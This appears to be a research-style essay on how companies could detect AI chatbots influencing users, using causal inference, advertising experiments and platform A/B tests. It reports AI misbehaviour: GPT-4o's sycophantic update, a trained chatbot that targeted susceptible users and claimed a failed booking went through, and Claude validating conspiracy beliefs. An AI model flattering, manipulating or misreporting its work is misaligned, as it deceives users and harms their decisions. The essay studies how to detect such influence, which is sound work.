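A version that uses only changes would fit the question better. The analyst would calculate how much the update raised each user's exposure and check whether behaviour changed more in users whose exposure rose more. The methods in the table that work this way recovered less of the effect. Tribbia attributes this to their fitting straight lines to an outcome that can't go below zero or above seven days a week. A model that accounts for those limits might do better.

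### Exposure to flattery

The same design could in principle measure influence. Instead of rating each version's quality, the company would give the old and new models the same set of prompts on each topic and rate how flattering or persuasive the replies are. If f_c is the flattery rating for topic c, a user's change in exposure is

Fᵢ = Σ_c w_ic × (f_c,new − f_c,old)

Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, an update raises flattery by 0.5 in relationship advice and by 0.1 in everything else. For users who spent 60% of their chats on relationships before the update, exposure to flattery rises by 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34. For those who spent 10%, it rises by 0.14. The company also tracks how often people ask the chatbot to approve a decision they have already made, which rises by 4 percentage points in the first group and 2 in the second. Dividing this 2-point difference by the 0.20 difference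 in exposure gives 10 points per unit of flattery. Flattery would then explain 3.4 points of the rise in the first group and 1.4 in the second, leaving 0.6 points in each for the season, publicity and anything else the groups shared.

Changes in flattery are in one respect easier to study than changes in quality. Companies advertise better coding, but they don't advertise that a chatbot will agree with users more about their personal lives. Publicity is therefore less likely to coincide with exposure to the change, and users are less likely to change their behaviour in anticipation.

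But the assumption about trends becomes much harder to believe. People who ask a chatbot about their relationships may be going through a divorce or becoming lonelier, and their behaviour could change over the next two months regardless of the model's replies. Sharma and colleagues found that signs of disempowerment had been increasing within high-risk topics for months, so trends probably already differed between users with different topic mixes. The company could check this by applying the exposure scores to the weeks before the update, when the scores should not predict how behaviour changes.

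Topic averages could also miss the most worrying cases. If a model misbehaved only with a few susceptible users, as the one Williams and colleagues trained did, its average flattery rating would hardly change on any topic, and the users it targeted would have the same exposure score as others with the same interests. Detecting this would require separate ratings for different kinds of user, and therefore some idea in advance of who might be targeted. New users also have no earlier topic mix to base a score on, and a more flattering chatbot may attract people who are especially open to flattery.

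An update may also make a model both more flattering and more helpful on the same topics. The regression would then have to include users' exposure to both changes, and if the two rise together, it can't separate their effects. eBay's model similarly couldn't separate the effect of a new version from the characteristics of the people who rushed to install it. If flattery rises by the same amount in every topic, all users have the same increase in exposure, so there is no less-exposed group for comparison.

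As with RDiT, an update that the company later withdraws would give better evidence, especially if it changed flattery more for some users than for others. Users with more exposure to the change should then shift their behaviour more after the update and shift back more after the company withdraws it. However, some effects of flattery, such as a decision to leave a spouse, won't reverse after the withdrawal.

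## How close do estimates from logs come to randomised results?

Von Brzeski and colleagues had no experiment to check their eBay estimates against, and Tribbia tested an estimator only on simulated users. A within-study comparison is a stricter test. Researchers run a randomised experiment, which gives the true effect apart from chance error. They then set the random control group aside, estimate the same effect from the remaining records, and measure how far this estimate is from the experimental result.

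In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde compared non-experimental estimates with the results of a randomised trial of a job-training programme, replacing the random control group with people from general surveys. Many of the standard methods gave the wrong answer. Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, explain why such comparisons can be hard to interpret. Replacement controls may live in other places or answer different survey questions, and those differences may cause errors that look like the result of not randomising. Small samples can also make it hard to tell whether adjustment worked. In one study of 445 people, the researchers concluded that it had, but even the unadjusted estimate was statistically indistinguishable from the experimental one, so there was no clear bias to remove. Large internet companies can avoid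 both problems because they record everyone's behaviour in the same way and have millions of users.

### Advertising campaigns measured twice

*A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) studied 15 ad campaigns on Facebook. In each one, Facebook randomly divided the advertiser's target audience into a test group, who could see the ads, and a control group, who couldn't. Many people in the test group never saw the ads, because they didn't visit Facebook or its system chose other ads for them. An advertiser without an experiment would have only the test group, and have to compare the people in it who saw the ads with those who didn't.

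In the fourth campaign, for a retailer, 0.045% of the test group and 0.033% of the control group bought something. Only 37% of the test group saw the ads, so the effect on those people was 0.012/0.37, or about 0.033 percentage points. They bought at a rate of 0.079%, which means that about 0.046% would have bought anyway and the ads raised their purchases by 73%. Without the control group, an analyst would compare their 0.079% with the 0.025% of people in the test group who didn't see the ads, and conclude that the ads had raised purchases by 216%. (Gordon and colleagues give this figure as 316%, but that is one rate as a percentage of the other. Their other raw comparisons contain the same slip, which the table corrects.)

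They then adjusted for age, gender, local census data, activity on Facebook and a "match score" that combines many of a user's characteristics. The last column gives the range of results from five ways of adjusting for everything at once.

| Campaign | True increase in purchases | Raw comparison | After full adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 73% | 216% | 37% to 100% |
| 1 | 30% | 117% | 49% to 94% |
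| 9 | 2.4% | 3,974% | 1,306% to 1,724% |
| 15 | 2.4% | 26% | −14% to −12% |

Estimates from logs were consistently wrong by more than a factor of three in seven of the 14 campaigns that measured purchases. In campaign 4, one method came within about a percentage point of the experimental result, but an analyst without the experiment couldn't have known which method to trust. In campaign 9, only 6.6% of the test group saw the ads, so Facebook's system could be very selective in choosing the people most likely to buy. In campaign 15, every fully adjusted estimate had the wrong sign.

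The usual check did not reveal this. In every campaign, after matching, the people who had seen the ads closely resembled those who hadn't on the recorded characteristics. The groups still differed in ways the researchers hadn't recorded. For campaign 9, they calculated that a missing variable would need five to ten times the explanatory power of all their data to account for the error.

Better data and newer methods brought estimates closer to randomised results, but not close enough. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) examined 663 Facebook experiments, using more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user and two methods. Stratification groups people by their predicted chance of seeing the ad and compares people within each group. Double machine learning also predicts who will buy, and combines the two predictions so that errors in either one affect the estimate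 less.

| Outcome | Median true increase | Double machine learning | Stratification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning improved on the raw comparison in about four out of five cases. It removed at least half of the error in 52% to 66% of cases, depending on the outcome, and at least 80% of the error in only 20% to 42% of cases. Both methods did better for ads aimed at new customers than for ads aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser, but the errors were still large.

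Gordon and colleagues attribute the errors more to the data than to the models. Each time Facebook has space for an ad, it holds an auction that uses constantly revised predictions about the user. It doesn't keep all of this information, so analysts can't fully adjust for the reasons a user was shown a particular ad.

### People who would have done it anyway

eBay used to pay search engines to show its links to people who searched for things like second-hand guitars. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2014), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, tested these ads by stopping them for 60 days in randomly chosen areas that accounted for 30% of eBay's American traffic. An ordinary regression without controls put the return on the advertising at more than 4,100%, and adjusting for time and place reduced this to about 1,400%. According to the experiment, the return was −63%, with a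 confidence interval from −124% to −3%. The adjustment had removed about two-thirds of the error and still made a losing investment look superb.

The ads attracted some new customers, but eBay spent most of the money on clicks by frequent customers who would have bought from it anyway. When eBay stopped paying for ads on searches that included its own name, free links replaced 99.5% of the lost clicks.

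Before-and-after comparisons can go wrong for a similar reason. People have to be online to see an ad, and on days when they are more active online they do more of everything. Lewis, Rao and Reiley (2015) call this activity bias in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, and give the example of a company that advertised on Yahoo's home page for one day. People who saw the ad searched for brand-related terms about twice as often that day as on the days before. But a randomly chosen control group, who saw an unrelated ad, had almost the same spike, and the ad increased these searches by only 5.1%.

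A chatbot company could make the same mistake by measuring each user's "after" period from their first chat with a new version. Suppose people open the app on 30% of days and the update has no effect. The first day of each person's "after" week is active by definition, so the average share of active days that week is (1 + 6 × 0.3)/7, or 40%, and activity appears to have risen by a third. Using the release date for everyone avoids this, as long as the analyst doesn't then drop the people who stayed away after it.

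Comparing people with their own past can still work when the differences between them are stable. In an earlier experiment with about 1.6 million customers of a retailer, ads on Yahoo raised sales by an estimated 5% or slightly less, although the estimate was too noisy to rule out zero. When the researchers discarded the control group and compared customers who had seen the ads with those who hadn't, the ads appeared to reduce sales, and the effect was three times as large. This happened because heavy users of Yahoo bought less from this retailer whether they saw its ads or not. Difference-in-differences, which compares how each group's purchases changed over time, removed this stable difference and gave an estimate close to the experiment's.

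These two cases also show what placebo tests can catch. *Causal inference from observational data* (Bojinov, Tu and colleagues, 2019), a guide based on work at LinkedIn, recommends running a placebo test on behaviour from before the treatment. This would have exposed the error in the retailer's case, because heavy Yahoo users were already buying less before the campaign. It could easily miss activity bias, which appears only on the day of exposure. To detect that bias, Lewis and colleagues suggest looking at an outcome that the ad shouldn't affect, such as searches for car rental after an ad for a film. Similarly, if a more flattering chatbot seems to increase requests to convert spreadsheets as much as requests for reassurance, people are probably just using it more.

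### How much past behaviour helps

The most encouraging comparison concerns how much friends influence people. Facebook randomly chose pairs of users and links, and hid posts in which the user's friends had shared the link. Users shared the link 0.130% of the time when they saw such a post and 0.019% of the time when Facebook hid it, so seeing the post made them 6.8 times as likely to share the link.

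Eckles and Bakshy then replaced the random control group with 677 million cases in which a user hadn't seen a friend share the link. This biases the comparison because friends tend to have similar interests, so people who see a friend share a link would be more likely than others to share it even if they hadn't seen the friend do so. The next table shows how much of this bias remained after each adjustment.

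| Adjusted for | Estimated ratio | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.5 | 320% |
| Age and gender | 22 | 231% |
| Age, gender and general Facebook activity | 20.0 | 195% |
| The same, plus past sharing from 3,703 other websites | 11.6 | 71% |
| Age, gender, general activity and past sharing from the same website | 8.8 | 29% |
| All of these | 7.4 | under 10% |

One relevant measure, how often someone had shared links from that website in the previous six months, helped more than thousands of less relevant ones. But it helped only if people had a history of sharing from the site. For the websites that had been least popular before the study, every method gave a similarly large overestimate. This is a problem for detecting AI influence, because the most worrying behaviours may be rare or new. If someone had never asked a chatbot about anything like whether to end their marriage, logs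 from before an update can't show how readily they would have let it decide.

The result in the last row of the table also looks better than it would if the effect were smaller. The full adjustment put the rate of sharing without the friend's post at 0.0175%, about 9% below the experimental figure of 0.0192%. That error hardly matters when the true ratio is 6.8. But if seeing the post had raised sharing by only 5%, the median effect of Facebook ads on final steps such as purchases, the same error would have made the increase look like 15% (1.05 × 0.0192/0.0175 = 1.15).

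Lewis and colleagues make a similar point with figures typical of Yahoo's retail experiments. Customers spend an average of $7 in two weeks, with a standard deviation of $75, and a successful campaign might add 35 cents. If the people who saw the ads differed from the rest in some unrecorded way that explained 0.01% of the variation in spending, this would create a false spending difference of $1.50, more than four times the real effect. The effect of an update that slightly changes many people's behaviour would be just as easy to misjudge.

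Long histories don't guarantee accurate estimates either. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) cites a 21-month experiment by Goli and colleagues at Pandora, a music-streaming service, which varied how many ads listeners heard. Goli and colleagues also tried methods that followed the same listeners over time, adjusted for many characteristics, or used other sources of chance variation in the number of ads. These methods' estimates of long-term effects were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. Of these comparisons, this one is the most relevant to slow influence because the treatment lasted long enough for habits to change.

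Biased estimates can still be useful for some decisions. Two organisations at the industry workshop behind Sigerson and colleagues' paper said they predicted long-term effects from observational data, and that these predictions usually led to the same launch decisions as the actual long-term results. That is reassuring for a company choosing which updates to release, but less so for anyone asking whether an update influenced people at all, since even a small constant error would make a harmless update look influential.

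### From adverts to updates

Most of these errors arose because whether people saw an ad or a post was related to what they would have done anyway. That kind of selection largely disappears when a company gives everyone an update on the same day. The main danger is then that another event changed behaviour at the same time. The Facebook comparisons hardly test for this, because people who saw the ads and people who didn't lived through the same weeks. We therefore can't use the errors in those comparisons to judge how wrong an RDiT estimate would be.

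The advertising results are more relevant when users or an algorithm decide who gets which version, as with app updates. Bojinov and colleagues explain that LinkedIn couldn't easily run A/B tests on new versions of its app because the app stores controlled the release, LinkedIn couldn't see which users were eligible, and anyone could update manually. Another example is OpenAI's redirection of some ChatGPT conversations to stricter models. If the redirected users seemed more distressed afterwards, this might only reflect the distress that had caused the redirection.

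None of these comparisons involved a chatbot, but a chatbot company could make one by keeping a holdout, a randomly chosen group of users who stay on the old version after a release. Suppose the flagged share of chats rises from 2.0% to 2.6% among updated users and from 2.0% to 2.4% in the holdout. A before-and-after analysis of the updated users alone would estimate the effect at 0.6 percentage points, and the experiment would estimate it at 0.2. The error of 0.4 points is the change in the holdout. If the company did this for many updates, it would learn how large such errors usually are. It would still miss any error that the two estimates share, such as one caused by a classifier that mislabels chats because of the new model's style.

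## What do platform A/B tests show, and what do they miss?

An A/B test randomly assigns users to different versions of a service over the same period. If a chatbot company gives half its users a new model in December, both halves experience the same Christmas and the same news, and contain about the same proportion of lonely people. Subtracting one group's average from the other's therefore removes the effects of trend and season (S), simultaneous events (E) and initial differences in who was using the service (C), apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. It also removes the effects of measurement changes (M) that affect both groups alike, such as a new filter for bots. It does not remove labelling errors caused by the new model's style.

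Even with randomisation, the company still has to decide what to measure and how long to run the test. The test also gives the right answer only if what happens in one group doesn't affect the other. This condition can fail when users influence one another or when a system learns from both groups' data. Experiments on social media have run into most of these problems. Several of these experiments also surveyed people about their opinions, so they provide some of the best evidence on whether changing an algorithm changes its users.

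### A comparison that changed during the experiment

During the 2020 American election, academics worked with Meta on experiments with Facebook and Instagram users. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of consenting users a feed with the newest posts first instead of the usual algorithm. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Yet over three months their political knowledge, polarisation and other key attitudes did not change significantly compared with those of users who kept the algorithm.

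*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a similar result from a second experiment, which cut the amount of content that 23,377 users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. The users saw less uncivil language and more content from the other side, but none of eight measures of their attitudes changed detectably. So user logs can show large changes in what people see and do even when their opinions stay much the same.

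Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The paper on the first experiment didn't report these changes. They affected its control group, which used the ordinary algorithm, and so altered the feed that Guess and colleagues compared with the chronological one.

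Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. In a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views was about 24% lower than usual between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 posts in the chronological feed were untrustworthy, compared with 59 in the algorithmic feed. If the emergency changes had cut the algorithmic feed's figure by 24% throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown 59/0.76, or about 78, and the reduction would be 22% instead of 41%. But that period covers only the last 51 of the experiment's 91 days, and allowing for this gives a reduction of about 32%.

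These figures are rough, partly because the two datasets define untrustworthy content differently. The 24% is also a before-and-after estimate, with the usual weaknesses of that method. The drop began on election day, and Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that a surge of election misinformation may have exaggerated it. Their criticism therefore casts doubt on the size of the original result but doesn't establish the correct size.

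Random assignment still made the two groups comparable, but it is unclear which algorithm the result applies to. An algorithm without the emergency changes might have had a different effect on what people saw, and perhaps on what they thought. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results, but not that their control group's algorithm had changed during the study.

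The researchers and their critics also disagree about Meta's role. According to Courthouse News, the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers hadn't discussed them much. Meta said it had been forthcoming. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, two members of the research team, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), rejected the suggestion that such projects had given companies control over how researchers coded their variables. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* counters that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. Readers needed to know about the changes to interpret the result, whoever is right about control. Readers of a chatbot test would likewise need to know if the company had reworded the old version's system prompt halfway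 through.

Even if Meta had changed nothing, the experiment would still have missed the algorithm's indirect influence. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that a ranking algorithm can influence people indirectly by rewarding certain kinds of post, which changes what users write. Someone who switches to a chronological feed still reads posts by people who have learned what the algorithm promotes. Both groups in the experiment were exposed to that influence, so the difference between them does not measure it.

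### Turning a feed on and turning it off

The Facebook experiments took something away from people who had used an algorithmic feed for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested turning the algorithm on as well as off. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed, the default, and a chronological one. The researchers recruited American users, randomly assigned each to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished the study, 1,206 had previously used the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one. The table shows how much switching feeds changed each outcome, in percentage points, compared with staying on the same feed.

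| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Every effect in the middle column is statistically significant at the 5% level, and none in the right-hand column is. Switching the algorithm on moved an index combining all the questions about policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Neither switch had a significant effect on which party people supported or how warmly they felt towards each side.

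Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry partly to changes in whom users follow. The algorithm showed users posts by conservative activists, and some users began following those activists and kept following them after returning to a chronological feed. Removing the algorithm therefore left part of its influence in place.

Noise alone doesn't explain the difference between the two columns. For opinions on the Trump investigations, the estimate for switching off is precise enough, with a margin of error of about 2.6 points, to rule out a fall as large as the 5.5-point rise from switching on. But the difference could partly reflect who was in each group. People who had chosen the chronological feed over the default may have been unusually responsive to an algorithm they weren't used to, and the experiment couldn't randomise which feed people had used before it began.

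Long-standing users of an algorithmic feed can also respond to a more targeted change. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to rerank the posts in 1,256 people's X feeds for ten days of the 2024 presidential campaign, according to whether the posts expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. Graham, who co-wrote the study of Elon Musk's engagement on X, reports that showing people less of this content changed their feelings about political opponents by more than two points on a 100-point scale, which would normally take about three years. Replacing a whole feed, by contrast, changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out.

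An update may therefore have influenced behaviour even if behaviour did not change after the company withdrew it. Similarly, Facebook's algorithm may have influenced people when they first encountered it, even though the experiments found no effect.

### A reminder to go to sleep

On a service that learns from its users, an experiment can change the algorithm too. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analysed a campaign on one of China's largest short-video apps. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded videos, mostly under thirty seconds long, telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the app raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The boost ended for each user once one of the videos had appeared in their feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000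 of these users with 100,000 from the control group.

The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. The treatment group used the app 14.75% more in the small hours than the control group, and 2.18% more overall. Only 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. If the reminders caused the whole difference, late-night use rose by about 93% among people who saw one because they were in the treatment group. That is a large effect for one short video, and Luo and colleagues also describe the effects as unusually large.

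The increase also outlasted the campaign. Total use remained about 1% higher for six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher after eight weeks. Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users less celebrity content than they wanted. When these users responded to the reminders, it learned of their interest and began recommending more related videos. In support of this, they found that topics closely associated with celebrity entertainment gained a larger share of people's feeds. Viewing of live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't choose, stayed the same.

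The evidence that the campaign raised use is much stronger than the evidence about why it did. Users also became more likely to watch whatever the app recommended, in almost every category. Luo and colleagues attribute this to better choices within each category, but people who had formed a habit of staying up with the app might also watch more of what it recommended. The change in topics is ambiguous too. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of games in people's feeds rose by 3.9%, while the share of celebrity entertainment itself rose by only 0.6%. If the app normally shows more games at 3 a.m. than at noon, people who stay up later will see more games even if the recommender's estimate of their tastes hasn't changed.

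What the recommender learns from one group can also affect the other. The app trains it on everyone's behaviour, so a video that becomes popular in the treatment group may rise in the control group's feeds too. Suppose a change adds ten minutes of daily use for people who receive it and, through the shared recommender, two minutes for everyone else. The measured effect will be eight minutes. Luo and colleagues treat their estimates as lower bounds for this reason, although they expect the bias to be limited because the treatment group was only a tenth of users and the boost altered about one in 400 of the videos each treated user was shown.

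The problem could be worse for a chatbot. If a company tests a flattering model on half its users and trains the next model on ratings from everyone, both groups will get a model that has learned from the flattery. The difference between the groups would disappear while the influence continued. The company could train a separate model on each group's data, but Sigerson and colleagues note that this separation can make an experiment differ from what happens after launch.

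### The ChatGPT update that did well in its test

OpenAI's test of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o had a simpler problem. The update made the model more sycophantic, or more likely to tell people what they want to hear, and the company wasn't measuring that. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

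The new model generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations. The company then gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests track ratings, preferences between pairs of replies and patterns of use. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to go with the favourable numbers. The company says the testers were concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly raise sycophancy, and that its release process had no evaluation that would have measured sycophancy.

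OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. It monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday 28 April it began returning users to an earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI writes that, besides flattering users, the withdrawn model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

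Four employees said that people in the A/B test were more likely to return each day to the new model, which OpenAI called HH. Their account appears in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI's own account doesn't cover whether people came back more often, although daily and weekly return rates had by then become an important measure inside the company.

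The two accounts differ about what the company knew. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. According to the article, this happened before the release. If so, some staff had already identified the problem as sycophancy, whereas OpenAI describes only a vague unease.

The A/B test may have measured cause and effect well. Both groups used ChatGPT during the same weeks, so the new model probably did make people return more often. The test therefore showed whether behaviour changed and whether the update caused it, which a before-and-after comparison struggles to do. But people may return more often because a chatbot is more useful or because it flatters them, and a count of visits can't distinguish the two. OpenAI's spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company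 watches return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". On that interpretation, any influence that brought people back would count in the update's favour.

Users liked the model in the test but complained as soon as everyone had it. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and the average user may have gone on liking it. The release itself may also have changed how people interpreted the praise. Someone who is privately told that their business plan is brilliant has little reason to doubt it until they learn that the chatbot also praised a plan for a café serving soggy cereal. A small test can't reproduce this effect because participants don't know what the model is telling everyone else.

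The withdrawal also makes a poor natural experiment. OpenAI returned users to GG, a version from late March, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said had been too sycophantic. An analyst who compared logs from before, during and after those few days in April would be comparing two sycophantic models, so finding little change would not show that sycophancy had little effect.

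After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and would block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B results looked good. But commercial pressure remained, and in October 2025, according to four employees, the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

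### Conversations that people rate highly

Anthropic's data suggest that user ratings can mislead a company in the same direction. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave potentially disempowering conversations above-average approval. This pattern was consistent across topics, so it didn't arise just because people rate personal advice more generously than help with code.

Ratings were also above average when the transcript showed that a user had adopted a false belief. In about fifty such cases, people had come to accept elaborate conspiracy theories or similar ideas that Claude had validated, and many appeared to have acted on them, such as by ending a relationship or sending a confrontational message. Most expressed continued belief rather than regret. Conversations in which people had acted against their own values did get low ratings, but this offers little reassurance because the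 classifiers often identified these conversations by the user's regret. Thumbs-down ratings may therefore be a reasonable warning of influence that people have noticed but a poor warning of influence they haven't.

These ratings don't come from an experiment, so they can't show that the disempowering replies caused the approval. Lonely people, for example, may be more likely both to ask Claude to make their decisions and to thank it warmly for any answer. People also rated whole conversations, and we don't know how they would have rated different replies. Anthropic labelled the conversations but had no randomised alternatives to compare them with. OpenAI did randomise its users, but it didn't measure sycophancy. A company could do both by running classifiers like Anthropic's on each group in an A/B test. If an update raised both approval and the share of conversations flagged, the approval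 would no longer be a good reason to release it.

### From two weeks to two years

Even a company that measures the right things may end its tests too soon. Sigerson and colleagues, whose paper came out of a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, report that experiments typically last between three days and three months. They cite a review of 13 organisations in which most experiments lasted two weeks or less. At least seven platforms have run some tests of a single feature for three months or longer.

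The experts were mostly not worried that a longer test would reverse the result. Netflix researchers examined 200 A/B tests and found that 95% would have led to the same launch decision after two weeks as after two months. Microsoft researchers couldn't find any experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction.

This is reassuring about the direction of effects over a couple of months, but not about their size. On social media, the experts estimate that a ranking change's effect on daily active users takes around a month to reach half its eventual size. If the effect approaches its final size at a steady proportional rate, a two-week test would capture only about 28% of it (1 − 2^(−14/30) = 0.28), and a two-month test about 75%. Both tests would show an effect in the same direction, but the two-week effect might be too small to distinguish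 from zero.

Long-run data also seldom include ordinary experiments with very large effects, good or bad, because teams usually stop them. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects develop.

Reversals do happen, and several of the known cases involve the quality of what people are shown.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
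| Facebook removed several quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group | More activity after one month, with about 0.4% more posts viewed | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in a holdout after three months |
| Facebook sent only its more relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |
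| Bing deliberately made its search results worse | People put more effort into refining their searches | People came back less often |

This is probably because people respond to a tempting headline straight away but take much longer to learn that the article usually disappoints them. A two-week test of clickbait would record the extra clicks and end before most people had lost patience. More activity can also be a sign of frustration, as in Bing's experiment, where users were working harder to complete the same task.

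The two-year Facebook result needs some caution because a company changes many other things in that time. Sigerson and colleagues point out that long experiments often compare two evolving services instead of measuring one fixed change. Removing the rule against clickbait may also have a larger effect as publishers learn to exploit its absence, but they'd have little reason to try in a small test.

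### Would the effects of manipulation reverse?

Some manipulation probably resembles clickbait, in that users approve at first and are disappointed later. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, a chatbot learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through. A real customer might give that conversation a thumbs up, arrive at the hotel to find no room, and stop using the chatbot. Flattery could have the same result if it encouraged someone to start a business that failed. In these cases, a long enough test would catch a problem that had looked like an improvement in a short one.

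This depends on users discovering what happened and blaming the chatbot for it. People who remain unaware of covert influence have no particular reason to leave. In Sharma and colleagues' study, people who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept them and gave high ratings. On X, people continued to follow accounts the algorithm had introduced them to. The effect of the sleep reminders on late-night use faded slowly and did not reverse within eight weeks, though the reminders were not meant to manipulate anyone into staying up.

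Dependence might even make an update look better over time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. People who were already struggling may have used it more, so heavy use may not have caused these outcomes. Either way, a rise in use can't be taken as a rise in wellbeing, however long it lasts.

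The clickbait cases are therefore a reason to run longer tests, but agreement between short-run and long-run engagement isn't evidence that an update is harmless. An update that permanently changed what people believed or wanted could pass an engagement test at two weeks and again at two years. A company would have to measure something other than use to find the change. Gauthier and colleagues detected the shift in political opinions on X because they asked people about politics. The logs alone would have shown that people were using X more and that a few had followed some new accounts.

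## What separates manipulation from other changes in behaviour?

Suppose three companies each run a flawless A/B test and find that an update made people 5% more likely to return the next day. The first company's maths tutor now explains fractions better, the second's health app now reminds people to take their tablets, and the third's chatbot now tells people their ideas are brilliant. All three companies have shown that the update caused the change, and their records of return visits could look identical. Only the chatbot looks manipulative, and the reasons for thinking so have little to do with the measured increase in return visits.

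### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* finds that definitions of manipulation draw on four conditions, though they differ about which ones are necessary.

A system has an incentive to change people if doing so raises its reward in training. Researchers can check for this incentive by drawing a causal diagram and looking for a path from the system's actions to its reward that runs through the user. For example, if a company trains a recommender to maximise total future clicks, the posts it shows now affect users' later tastes, which affect their later clicks. Researchers can't find this path in user logs, because it depends on how the company trained the system. Knowing the reward isn't always enough either, since a language model can also learn manipulative behaviour by imitating the novels and web pages in its training data.

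As the paper uses the word, a system has intent if its behaviour makes sense as the result of planning towards some objective and not as an accident, so intent doesn't require a mind. One sign would be the system changing its approach to keep its influence. If users stopped responding to praise and a chatbot switched to making them feel guilty for leaving, that would look like planning. Logs can help detect such a switch if they include the chatbot's replies.

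Influence is covert to the extent that people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. In the paper's terms, influence that people know about is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they don't. Asking people whether they are aware of the influence can give wrong answers, because they may be mistaken about how the system works and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. Logs are even less informative, since someone who never mentions a chatbot's flattery may not have noticed it or may not mind. It's also unclear what has to be hidden for influence to count as covert. People who use ChatGPT know they are talking to an AI, but probably few know which of their reactions OpenAI has used in training.

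Harm is the hardest condition to apply. On one definition, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Logs can sometimes help estimate what people would have done without an update, but not whether they would have been better off. Some manipulation may also be beneficial. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, largely because people don't bother to opt out, and one could call this a helpful nudge or object that it bypasses people's judgement. Some researchers avoid the problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but that would also include a system that chooses the order of maths exercises specifically to change what students believe.

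### What users would have become anyway

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to identify unwanted influence without having to say which changes are good. They list a few changes they trust, called "safe shifts", and flag any recommender that takes people far from them. One candidate is no change at all. Another is the "natural" shift, which is how a person's tastes would have changed if they had seen random recommendations. They use random recommendations as a stand-in for having no recommender.

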